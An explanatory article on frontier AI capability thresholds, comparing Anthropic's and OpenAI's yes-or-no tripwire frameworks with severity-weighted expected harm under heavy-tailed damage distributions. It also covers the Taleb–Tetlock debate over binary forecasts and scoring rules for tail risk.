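# Yes-or-no capability thresholds and severity-weighted harm in frontier AI evaluations

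## Capability thresholds, severity and heavy-tailed harm

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Many of these companies tie their safety measures to the results through capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the company is supposed to apply stated safeguards or pause development.

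A capability threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, but the harm that developers want to prevent varies greatly in size. An attack can kill ten people or ten million. A developer may correctly judge whether each model crosses the threshold and still know little about how much harm to expect. This gap is widest where a few enormous events account for most of the damage, as with epidemics, which dominate the worry about AI and biology.

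### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, compares the three main kinds of threshold that developers and regulators use. The simplest is based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model from a smaller run, and a large run can produce a harmless one, so the Forum recommends compute only as an initial filter. Lawmakers have used it in roughly that way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) cites compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in a US executive order rescinded in January 2025.

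A risk threshold, at the other end, limits the probability and severity of harm itself rather than what a model can do. Aviation regulators use one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to what society cares about, but considers them hard to apply to AI, which lacks the accident records and well-understood failure modes of aircraft. Raman and colleagues add that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range, while a rule needs a single cutoff. Some researchers still want risk thresholds to come first, and draw on industrial safety for the method.

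Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, because capability is more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. They have become the usual choice. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. However, capability thresholds leave out context. A model gets the same score on a capability test whether ten people or a hundred million will have access to it, and whether or not society has defences against its misuse.

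### If-then commitments

The practice dates from September 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy set out ascending "AI safety levels", modelled loosely on US biosafety rules for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements of the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define their own thresholds.

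Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the early versions of if-then commitments, described their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if necessary. Capability X is the tripwire, a capability threshold that triggers a response agreed in advance. Karnofsky's example is a model that can advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

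Much of the appeal lay in making the promise early. People who expect such a model within a year and people who never expect one can accept the same commitment, because the sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing. Some protections also take years to build, and a company that expects to need strong defences against theft of its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can start hiring before the need arises. Describing the capability gives test designers a definite target. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without a threshold set in advance, safety decisions become ad hoc and outsiders have no standard to hold a developer to.

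These are good reasons, and they are reasons about how organisations make and keep promises. The size of the harm enters at an earlier stage, when somebody chooses where the tripwire should go. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, he wrote, the test should be whether the protections reduce expected damage by more than they cost, counting the benefits that society loses through delay. He and his collaborators made rough estimates along these lines, though none of the underlying threat analysis had yet reached an in-depth public report. (Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

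Setting a tripwire therefore involves something close to a calculation of expected harm, but testing for it only requires finding out whether the model has the ability. The resulting "yes" or "no" doesn't record how much harm was expected, which can differ greatly between tripwires. Among his six candidate tripwires, Karnofsky considered trillions of dollars of damage plausible for a model that coaches novices in making biological weapons, by comparison with COVID-19. For a model that greatly speeds up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, he thought tens of billions of dollars a year plausible and called the overall case weaker.

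### From a test score to a decision

Developers apply three successive thresholds between testing a model and acting on the results, and each reduces a quantity to a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because the company describes all three thresholds.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the results with "indicative thresholds", performance levels chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks in autonomous operation would count as showing early signs of the ability to replicate itself. Under such a rule, scores of 5% and 49% give the same result, as do 51% and 95%. The result doesn't show how far the model was from the threshold or how its failures were distributed. A model that fails at one stage of a long task, where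 a human helper could step in, may get the same mark as one that fails at scattered points throughout.

Test scores can also mislead by understating what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to prompt it or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capability. Anthropic set its tests to trigger below the capability level that worried it, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), and promised to test again after every fourfold increase. A buffer makes a developer less likely to pass the threshold without knowing it, but a yes-or-no result still doesn't show how far the model is from the threshold.

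Next, experts judge whether the model has crossed the capability threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, makes this judgement. The panel can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour. Because the panel weighs all the evidence, it can consider some of the information that the comparison of scores lost. OpenAI reported that the panel reviewed the models o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

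A yes-or-no finding leaves out how sure the experts were. A panel that puts the chance of a crossing at 55% and one that puts it at 95% can both return "crossed". The finding also leaves out the amount of uplift, which is the extra success a person has at a harmful task with an AI model, compared with existing tools. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives novices "meaningful" assistance of this sort, so a model that doubles a novice's chance of success and one that multiplies it by twenty could both qualify.

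The last yes-or-no threshold concerns safeguards. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. The advisory group reads a report on the safeguards, which assesses residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can recommend release, request more testing or call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Two releases whose residual risks differ tenfold look alike from outside if the company judges the safeguards sufficient in both cases.

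Some of this loss is unavoidable because a company must eventually reduce every consideration to a single decision about whether to release a model. The loss matters when the missing information would have changed the response, for example by justifying stronger protections against the ability with the worse possible outcome.

### Severity, expected harm and heavy tails

Severity is the size of the damage if a harmful event happens, measured in deaths or money. Frontier developers have mostly handled it by setting a minimum threshold. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and Anthropic used nearly the same figures in 2023. Such a threshold puts five thousand deaths in the same category as fifty million deaths. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that "the long tail of catastrophes could be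 significantly worse than even this".

Two further quantities help show what a floor leaves out. The exceedance probability is the chance that damage in a given period exceeds a stated size. Expected harm is the average damage over all outcomes, weighted by probability. Take two invented risks, each with a 1% chance per year of an event that costs more than $10 billion. With the first, the event always costs $20 billion. With the second, it has a 90% chance of costing $20 billion and a 10% chance of costing $5 trillion. Both risks have a 1% exceedance probability at $10 billion, but expected harm is $200 million a year for the first and about $5.2 billion a year for the second, about 26 times as much.

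A forecaster who gave both a 1% probability would be right about both. Such a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. But calibration on the question "will damage exceed $10 billion?" carries no information about the $5 trillion outcome.

How much this matters depends on the field. Human heights, for example, are distributed differently from epidemic deaths. If men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, about one man in 44 is taller than 189 centimetres, one in 740 is taller than 196, and one in 3.5 million is taller than 210. Each extra centimetre reduces the proportion of taller men by a larger factor than the one before, and nobody is twice the average height. If Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 272 centimetres, joined a thousand people of ordinary height,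 he would account for less than 0.2% of the group's total height.

A single epidemic can also kill far more people than many smaller ones combined. The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed fewer than 800 people, while the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. Even on the lowest estimate, COVID-19 would account for about nine-tenths of the combined deaths from itself and a thousand outbreaks the size of SARS. Pandemics can be deadlier still. The same paper quotes estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population, which would be more than 160 million people today, and that the Black Death killed 30% of Europe's.

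Damage that behaves like this has a heavy tail, or fat tail, meaning very large events are common enough to dominate the average. Statisticians often describe it with a power law, in which the chance of damage above x falls as x to the power −α. Here α is the tail index, and a lower α means a heavier tail.

The value of α determines how much larger events add to expected harm. If α is 2, the probability of exceeding a given level of damage falls a hundredfold when that level is ten times higher, and events between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths add only a tenth as much to expected harm as events between 1,000 and 10,000. If α is 1, the probability falls tenfold, and each tenfold band of deaths adds the same amount. If α is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the band below it, so expected harm depends mostly on the largest possible events. The probability of exceeding a single line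 cannot distinguish these cases, although the expected harm above that line differs enormously between them. Past experience is also a poor guide to average harm, because a few decades without a great epidemic will make the average look far lower than it is.

Nobody has a record of AI-caused catastrophes from which to estimate α, so the argument for heavy tails in AI risk relies on evidence from the fields where the harm would occur. That evidence is good for pandemics and weaker for cyberattacks. Karnofsky describes cyberattacks causing tens of billions of dollars of damage in some years, and many years with no such attacks. The damage is uneven, but the worst incident for which he gives a cost, the 2017 NotPetya attack at $10 billion, is less than a thousandth of the $13.8 trillion in lost output that one estimate attributes to COVID-19.

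### Four questions for a threshold design

A severity-weighted measure gives larger harms more weight than smaller ones, rather than recording only whether a threshold was crossed. Threshold designs differ in how close they come to doing this, and four questions help to compare them.

A yes-or-no threshold can apply to ability, probability or damage, and often applies to a mixture of them. Karnofsky's example of the weapons adviser sets thresholds for ability (whether the model can advise as an expert would) and probability (whether the user's chance of success exceeds 10%). It also requires the damage to be catastrophic, but doesn't specify an exact amount. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is defined only by ability, although potential damage is the reason for tracking biology at all.

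Having several thresholds can help the response grow with damage above the first one. OpenAI has a second level, Critical, at which the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But thresholds usually mark steps in ability, so the response keeps pace with damage only if greater ability brings proportionately greater damage. The response also stops growing above the highest threshold.

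Harms that fall below a threshold can add up across many models and users. If a hundred models each add a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe in a year, and the chances are independent, the combined chance is about 9.5%, even though each model would stay under a 1% limit. Slow harms raise a similar problem. Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than damage that builds up over many lesser incidents. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and in 2025 it removed persuasion from its framework because the risks did not fit its criteria. Raman and colleagues object to this narrowing, arguing that the cumulative effects of widely used systems may be the most likely harms.

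Testers may be unable to tell which side of a threshold a model is on. In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warned that it would probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He proposed using a "limit eval", the hardest practical test, such as having a model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model passed, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it had the real capability and act accordingly.

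Looking back after two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that risk was low, but the results did not show that risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic put the safeguards in place as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer tries to specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument that the model is safe.

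In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reported that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. That finding is consistent with a 5% chance that Astra had reached the level or a 60% chance. If the potential harm is heavy-tailed, even a 5% chance may justify expensive precautions, but how much to spend depends on the size of the damage, which the finding does not estimate.

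## The Taleb–Tetlock dispute: what a calibrated yes-or-no forecast leaves out

Forecasting researchers were arguing about yes-or-no answers and the size of harm years before AI developers adopted capability thresholds. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader best known for *The Black Swan*, argues that skill at yes-or-no forecasting is nearly worthless when damage has a heavy tail. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent much of his career measuring and improving such forecasts, and thinks they help even people who mainly worry about catastrophe. They wrote a paper together in 2013 and later disagreed in print about what it meant.

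### Expected harm above a line

Let K be a damage threshold, such as 1,000 deaths, and let P(x) be the probability that an event killing more than x people occurs in a given year. We want to find the expected number of deaths per year from events that kill more than K people.

Any event above the line kills at least K people, so those deaths contribute K × P(K) to the average. Events above the line also kill people beyond the first K. The 1,001st death occurs only if the toll passes 1,000, and the 50,000th only if it passes 49,999, so each further death adds the exceedance probability at its own point on the scale. Adding these up beyond K gives an integral:

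Expected harm above K = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K upward.

A yes-or-no forecast gives P(K), which is enough to calculate K × P(K). The integral depends on how quickly the exceedance probability falls above K, which cannot be determined from a forecast for K alone.

If the tail follows a power law, P(x) equals P(K) × (K/x)^α. For α above 1, the integral comes to K × P(K) / (α − 1), and the sum simplifies:

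Expected harm above K = α/(α − 1) × K × P(K).

The multiplier α/(α − 1) is 1.5 when α is 3, 3 when α is 1.5, and 11 when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the exceedance probability falls so slowly that the average is infinite unless something caps the damage. The world's population caps the number of deaths, but the average then depends on the size of that cap.

Under a bell curve, multiplying a threshold K by the probability of exceeding it, P(K), gives nearly all of the expected value from outcomes above K. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) includes a table of examples. When 1% of outcomes exceed K, the expected value from those outcomes is 1.14 times K × P(K), and when one in 10,000 does, it is 1.06 times. The approximation therefore improves as events get rarer, whereas under a power law it never improves, however high K is.

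### Four systems with the same forecast

Four hypothetical AI systems each have a 1% chance per year of causing an event that kills more than 1,000 people. Above 1,000, the number of deaths follows a power law with a different α for each system. No event can kill more than 8 billion people, so the power law stops there and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Tail index α | Median deaths per event | Mean deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
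|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,260 | 1,500 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 1,590 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 15,900 | 159 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2.8 million | 28,000 |

The median toll when α is 0.5 is only about three times the median when α is 3, so someone who had seen one or two events from each system might consider them comparable. But the mean tolls differ by a factor of about 1,900. When α is 0.5, roughly 89% of the expected deaths come from events that kill more than 100 million people. Only about one event in 360 is that large, so at an average of one event per century, the expected wait for one is about 36,000 years.

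A forecaster who gives each system a 1% chance of crossing the line is perfectly calibrated for all four. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 in a year without an event and 0.9801 in a year with one, so its expected score is 0.0099. All four systems get the same expected score because it doesn't depend on α.

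The Brier score is also a weak guide to small probabilities. A forecaster who always put the chance at zero would have an expected score of 0.0100, only 0.0001 worse than the calibrated forecaster's. If the system had an α of 0.5, that forecaster would overlook 28,000 expected deaths a year.

### Taleb's case against yes-or-no forecasts

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), Taleb and Tetlock divided payoffs into "binaries", which depend only on whether something happens, and "vanilla" payoffs, which vary with its size. They wrote that real-world exposures are mostly vanilla, but that researchers and decision-makers often confuse them with binaries. They warned that using binary bets to protect against a vanilla loss can be disastrous.

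Taleb later illustrated the point with a trader who believes the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The belief and the bet are consistent, because a small chance of a very large fall can outweigh a large chance of a small rise. He also gives the example of an investment that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement. A forecaster correctly predicts that the average movement over a week will be below 1. If the price moves by 1 on five days and stays still on two, the investment gains 2. If it stays still for six days and moves by 5 on the seventh, the average movement is the same, about 0.71, but the investment loses 18.

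Probability and expected payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this for a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve common in finance, by holding its mean fixed while uncertainty grows. By his formulas, raising the spread parameter from 1 to 3 lowers the chance of exceeding the mean from 31% to 7%, but raises the expected payoff from outcomes above the mean from 69% to 93% of the mean. Someone who tracked only the probability would conclude that the exposure had shrunk.

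He used the same gap to question a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate the chance of rare dangers such as floods and botulism. People may not separate how likely a danger is from how bad it would be. With an α of 1.16, someone who gave the full expected harm when asked for the probability would appear to overestimate it more than sevenfold, even if they judged the danger correctly.

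Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, applied the argument to COVID-19 and attacked Tetlock's work directly. They wrote of a "superforecasting" masquerade, a reference to "superforecasters", Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records. They considered exceedance probabilities "essentially useless for risk management purposes". Insurers instead use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

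Taleb and colleagues argue that average damage may take much more data to estimate than a forecaster's average Brier score, which settles down fairly quickly because each forecast's score lies between 0 and 1. They report that when the tail index, α, is about 1.13, a sample average needs 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. They would treat anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice, and they cite an estimate below 1 for pandemic deaths. They argue that α itself is easier to estimate, so analysts should estimate the shape of the tail and plan around that.

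Taleb and colleagues also argued that where harm multiplies, as in an epidemic, and could threaten survival, policymakers should require evidence of no harm before relaxing precautions, because evidence of harm may come too late. In their view, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should leave the plane before take-off. They limited this rule to systemic, multiplying risks and conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous.

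### Tetlock's answer and Taleb's reply

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the superforecasting programme had never tried to estimate the tails of distributions. The programme grew out of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to improve its analysts' probability estimates. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and to which experts assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a control group and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

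Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that forecasting and policymaking are separate jobs. A forecaster tries to tell real threats from false ones, and a policymaker decides how many false alarms to accept for each real threat caught. In an illustration based on rough estimates of skill, when both groups catch half of all real events, superforecasters raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens and ordinary forecasters in 31%. Better forecasting therefore means fewer false alarms at any level of caution. Tetlock and colleagues take Taleb's concern to be that policymakers should accept many more false alarms when the stakes are systemic, and nothing in their programme prevents that.

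This division of labour is fair, but it leaves the policymaker to find out how severe the threat is. Neither a curve of true and false alarms nor a Brier score measures the size of an event.

The stronger part of Tetlock and colleagues' answer is their argument against precaution. If forecasters can't distinguish plausible disasters from implausible ones, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story can block a technology. Their examples are genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. To apply Taleb's concession about frivolous claims, someone has to identify them, which requires judging probabilities, even if nobody writes the numbers down.

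Tetlock and his colleagues also conceded that they expected the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the methods stopped helping. They agreed that for a war that might kill millions, forecasters should give a probability distribution over possible death tolls, scored differently from yes-or-no forecasts.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *The Probability Conflation*. Using the formula for expected harm above a threshold, they pointed out that under heavy tails this harm can be far larger than the probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the threshold's size. They concluded that being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" on the expected harm. They also rejected the claim by Tetlock and his co-authors that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary.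 They said it had argued the opposite, and that Taleb had refused to join the intelligence community's forecasting exercise for this reason.

In the reply, Taleb and colleagues also proved that a modest and well-behaved error in a probability can produce an infinite average error in the toll estimated from it. Suppose a planner deciding how many hospital beds to prepare wants to know what toll has a given chance of being exceeded. Under a power law, that toll is proportional to the probability raised to the power −1/α. If the planner's probability is twice the correct one, the toll is wrong by a factor of 1.26 when α is 3 and by a factor of 4 when α is 0.5.

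More recent evidence on forecasters' skill concerns ordinary questions more than extreme events. In 2022, a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that the two groups had performed about equally well. Nobody yet knows whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over longer periods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* defers this to questions that resolve by 2030. One of those is how many international health emergencies will each cause at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two. If there are two, the forecast will count as correct whether they kill 20,000 people in total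 or 20 million.

### When a probability is a good guide to expected harm

Skill at forecasting probabilities can still be informative about expected harm, because expected harm is a constant multiple of the exceedance probability if α and the cap stay fixed. For the invented system with an α of 1.5, raising the yearly probability from 1% to 2% raises expected deaths from 30 to 60, and a forecast that is 20% too high makes the estimate of expected deaths 20% too high. This proportionality also holds when α is 0.5, provided a cap makes the average finite. A developer comparing two versions of one model for the same kind of attack could therefore learn a good deal from well-calibrated probabilities.

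The claim is much closer to true when systems have different tails. A system with an α of 3 and a 10% yearly chance of crossing the 1,000-death line has about 150 expected deaths a year. A system with an α of 0.5 and a 0.01% chance has about 280. Ranking by probability would put the first system on top because it is a thousand times more likely to cross the line, even though its expected harm is lower. A single system's tail can also change. If its α fell from 1.5 to 1 while its yearly probability halved to 0.5%, it would look safer in a yes-or-no forecast, but its expected deaths would rise from 30 to about 79 a year.

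An unknown cap on the death toll causes a similar problem when the tail is heavy. Suppose better vaccines and faster detection reduced the largest possible toll from 8 billion to 80 million. With an α of 3, the mean would hardly change. With an α of 1, it would fall from about 15,900 deaths per event to 11,300, and with an α of 0.5, from 2.8 million to 280,000. The probability of killing more than 1,000 people would stay at 1% in all three cases, so a yes-or-no forecast would not reflect the drop in expected deaths, even the 90% drop when α is 0.5.

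The value of better probability estimates therefore depends on how much of the uncertainty about expected harm comes from the probability. If experts disagree a hundredfold about how likely an attack is and only threefold about its average toll, better estimates of the probability would remove most of that uncertainty. They would remove little of it if experts disagreed mainly about the toll.

Yes-or-no forecasts at several death-toll thresholds recover some of the information that a single forecast leaves out. For the four systems, the yearly chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 0.001% when α is 3, 0.03% when α is 1.5, 0.1% when α is 1 and 0.3% when α is 0.5. If the tails really followed power laws, two accurate forecasts would therefore be enough to tell the systems apart. But for a heavy tail, the most important forecasts are those at the highest thresholds, where outcomes are too rare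 to check them against. Taleb and colleagues also object that a curve of exceedance probabilities built from past events necessarily misses extremes that have not happened yet.

Developers could instead ask experts how large the damage would be, but the answers are hard to combine. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appear to have a very fat tail. His simulations show that averages drawn from such distributions may not converge. Consulting more experts may therefore not produce a stable estimate of severity, whereas an average of probabilities can't grow without limit because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

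### Setting the cut-off by expected harm

The best defence of thresholds against Taleb's criticism is that a decision to apply a safeguard needs a cut-off, however good the estimates are, and a developer can take severity into account when choosing that cut-off.

Suppose a set of safeguards costs $200 million a year and halves the risk, and that society values each death averted at $10 million. The safeguards are worth buying if they avert more than 20 deaths a year on average, which means the system would have to cause more than 40 expected deaths a year without them. The break-even yearly probability of an event is therefore 40 divided by the mean number of deaths per event. It is 2.7% when α is 3, 1.3% when α is 1.5, 0.25% when α is 1 and 0.0014% when α is 0.5.

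If the forecast is 1% for each system, the developer should buy the safeguards for the systems with α of 1 and 0.5 but not for the other two. Comparing the probability with each system's cut-off gives the right decision in every case, because the cut-offs are set according to severity. A uniform cut-off of 2% would leave all four systems unprotected, including the one with 28,000 expected deaths a year.

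The rule is a case of a general result that Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) restate for machine learning in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. For a calibrated forecast, the best cut-off equals the cost of acting divided by the loss from failing to act. When α is 3, the safeguards would save an average of 750 lives per event, worth $7.5 billion, so the cut-off is $200 million divided by $7.5 billion, which is again 2.7%.

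The rule also helps with a disagreement about the value of forecasting skill. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in 2019 if the estimated probability of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% could matter to anyone. In the invented example, moving from 1% to 10% changes the decision when α is 3 or 1.5, because the probability passes the cut-off. When α is 1 or 0.5, the safeguards were already worth buying at 1%. Moving from 15% to 17% changes none of the four decisions, although it might matter for a more expensive safeguard with a cut-off of 16%.

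*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a similar approach for AI developers. A company would first decide what probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold where the estimated risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. It would rely mainly on the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. Measuring different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, would also help the company avoid applying strict safeguards to one danger and lax ones to another equally harmful one.

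Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, but not how likely that harm was. The researchers thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to determine a threshold on their own, and wanted developers to weigh them alongside other considerations.

Uncertainty about α makes this difficulty worse and raises expected harm. Suppose a developer assigns a 99% probability to α being 3 and a 1% probability to α being 0.5. The mean toll is then about 29,800 deaths per event, and the break-even probability drops from 2.7% to 0.13%. The 1% chance of a very heavy tail accounts for nearly all of the change. Taleb proves a version of this for α above 1, where uncertainty about α raises expected harm above its value at the average α. Tetlock's objection applies here too, since someone has to judge whether the probability of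 the heavy tail is 1%, 10% or one in a million, and the decision may depend on the answer.

Taleb and colleagues would reject the calculation for the worst risks. They compare it to a cost-benefit analysis of Russian roulette, where a player who loses can't make up the loss in later rounds. The break-even rule values the last 10 million deaths in an extinction the same as 10 million deaths spread over a century of smaller disasters. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths should use a lower cut-off. How much lower is a moral judgement, so estimating α can't settle it.

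### Scoring forecasts of extreme damage

A cut-off based on expected harm requires good forecasts of severity, and people learn to forecast well partly by seeing their scores. Statisticians prefer proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but it gives little weight to the probabilities that matter here.

Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score equals the average loss from acting on a forecast if every cut-off from 0 to 100% is equally likely. All four break-even probabilities in the example are at or below about 2.7%, a range that receives only 2.7% of the weight. Logarithmic scoring, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, puts much more weight on low cut-offs. Those between 0.001% and 0.01% count about as much as those between 1% and 10%. Tetlock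 and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for tail risks because it gives a very bad score to a forecaster who dismisses a rare event that then occurs. Flores and colleagues also derive versions of both scores that cover only the range of cut-offs a decision-maker considers plausible.

These scores still apply to whether an event happens. Proper scoring rules also exist for forecasts of a whole distribution of damage, but they have a serious weakness in the extreme tail. The true distribution never has a worse expected score than another forecast. But Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, for any proper scoring rule, a forecast with a much heavier tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

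The proof blends the true distribution with a tiny share of one that has a heavier tail. As that share shrinks towards zero, properness forces the expected score of the blend towards the score of the truth. But the blend keeps the heavier distribution's tail index, α, however small the share, because the heavier distribution dominates far enough out in the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb proved separately that no scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting the correct tail index as a single number.

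The four systems show how much this can matter. Suppose the true α is 3, and a forecaster's distribution of deaths per event gives 99.9% weight to the correct distribution and 0.1% to the one with an α of 0.5. For any number of deaths, the forecaster's probability that an event will exceed it is wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points, which adds at most one millionth to the expected Brier score. But the forecaster's mean is about 4,300 deaths per event, nearly three times the correct 1,500. Without a cap on damage, the forecaster's mean would be infinite.

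A cap does limit the damage from such errors. If the heavy-tailed share were one in a million, the mean would be about 1,503, so the forecast would be nearly right about expected harm even though its tail index was badly wrong up to the cap. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often care less about the tail index than about quantities like a high quantile or the expected shortfall, and that scoring rules handle these quantities better. But they also warn that the scores may vary too much to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones with a realistic number of observations.

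Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proved that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve the problem. They propose testing the calibration of extreme forecasts by checking whether damage exceeds a high threshold as often as predicted, and by as much as predicted. A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. In one of their examples, conditions vary from case to case, and the forecaster, who has no information about them, guesses at random from the right range. On average, the forecaster gives the correct probability of exceeding any threshold. But very large outcomes occur mostly under dangerous conditions, which the forecaster has usually failed to predict, so these outcomes exceed the threshold by far more than predicted.

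Forecasts of the tail index α can be scored directly if enough large losses are available. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, take the largest losses in a sample and divide each by the next loss below them, which serves as the cutoff. If the four largest losses are 40, 20, 12 and 10, dividing the top three by the fourth gives ratios of 4, 2 and 1.2. As the sample grows and the cutoff rises with it, the distribution of these ratios comes to depend only on α, so forecasts with different tail indices receive different scores. A fixed cutoff, however high, doesn't guarantee different scores, because it tests only one part of the distribution.

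Bladt and Øhlenschlæger tried the method on American motor insurance claims for bodily injury, where large losses are common enough to rank five competing models. When they split the claims by policyholder characteristics, one split gave the same ranking as the full sample but another changed it, which suggests that tail heaviness differed between groups of drivers within a single line of insurance.

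## Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

No AI-assisted epidemic is known to have happened, so nobody can check a forecast of the harm against past cases, the way motor insurers can check a forecast of extreme losses against thousands of claims. Anthropic therefore decides which safeguards to apply based on what a model can do. Its policy describes two abilities that matter for biological and chemical weapons.

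Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and asks whether the model would let them finish a project that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with nothing better than the AI models of 2023, so a model can cross the threshold even if its competitors are equally helpful.

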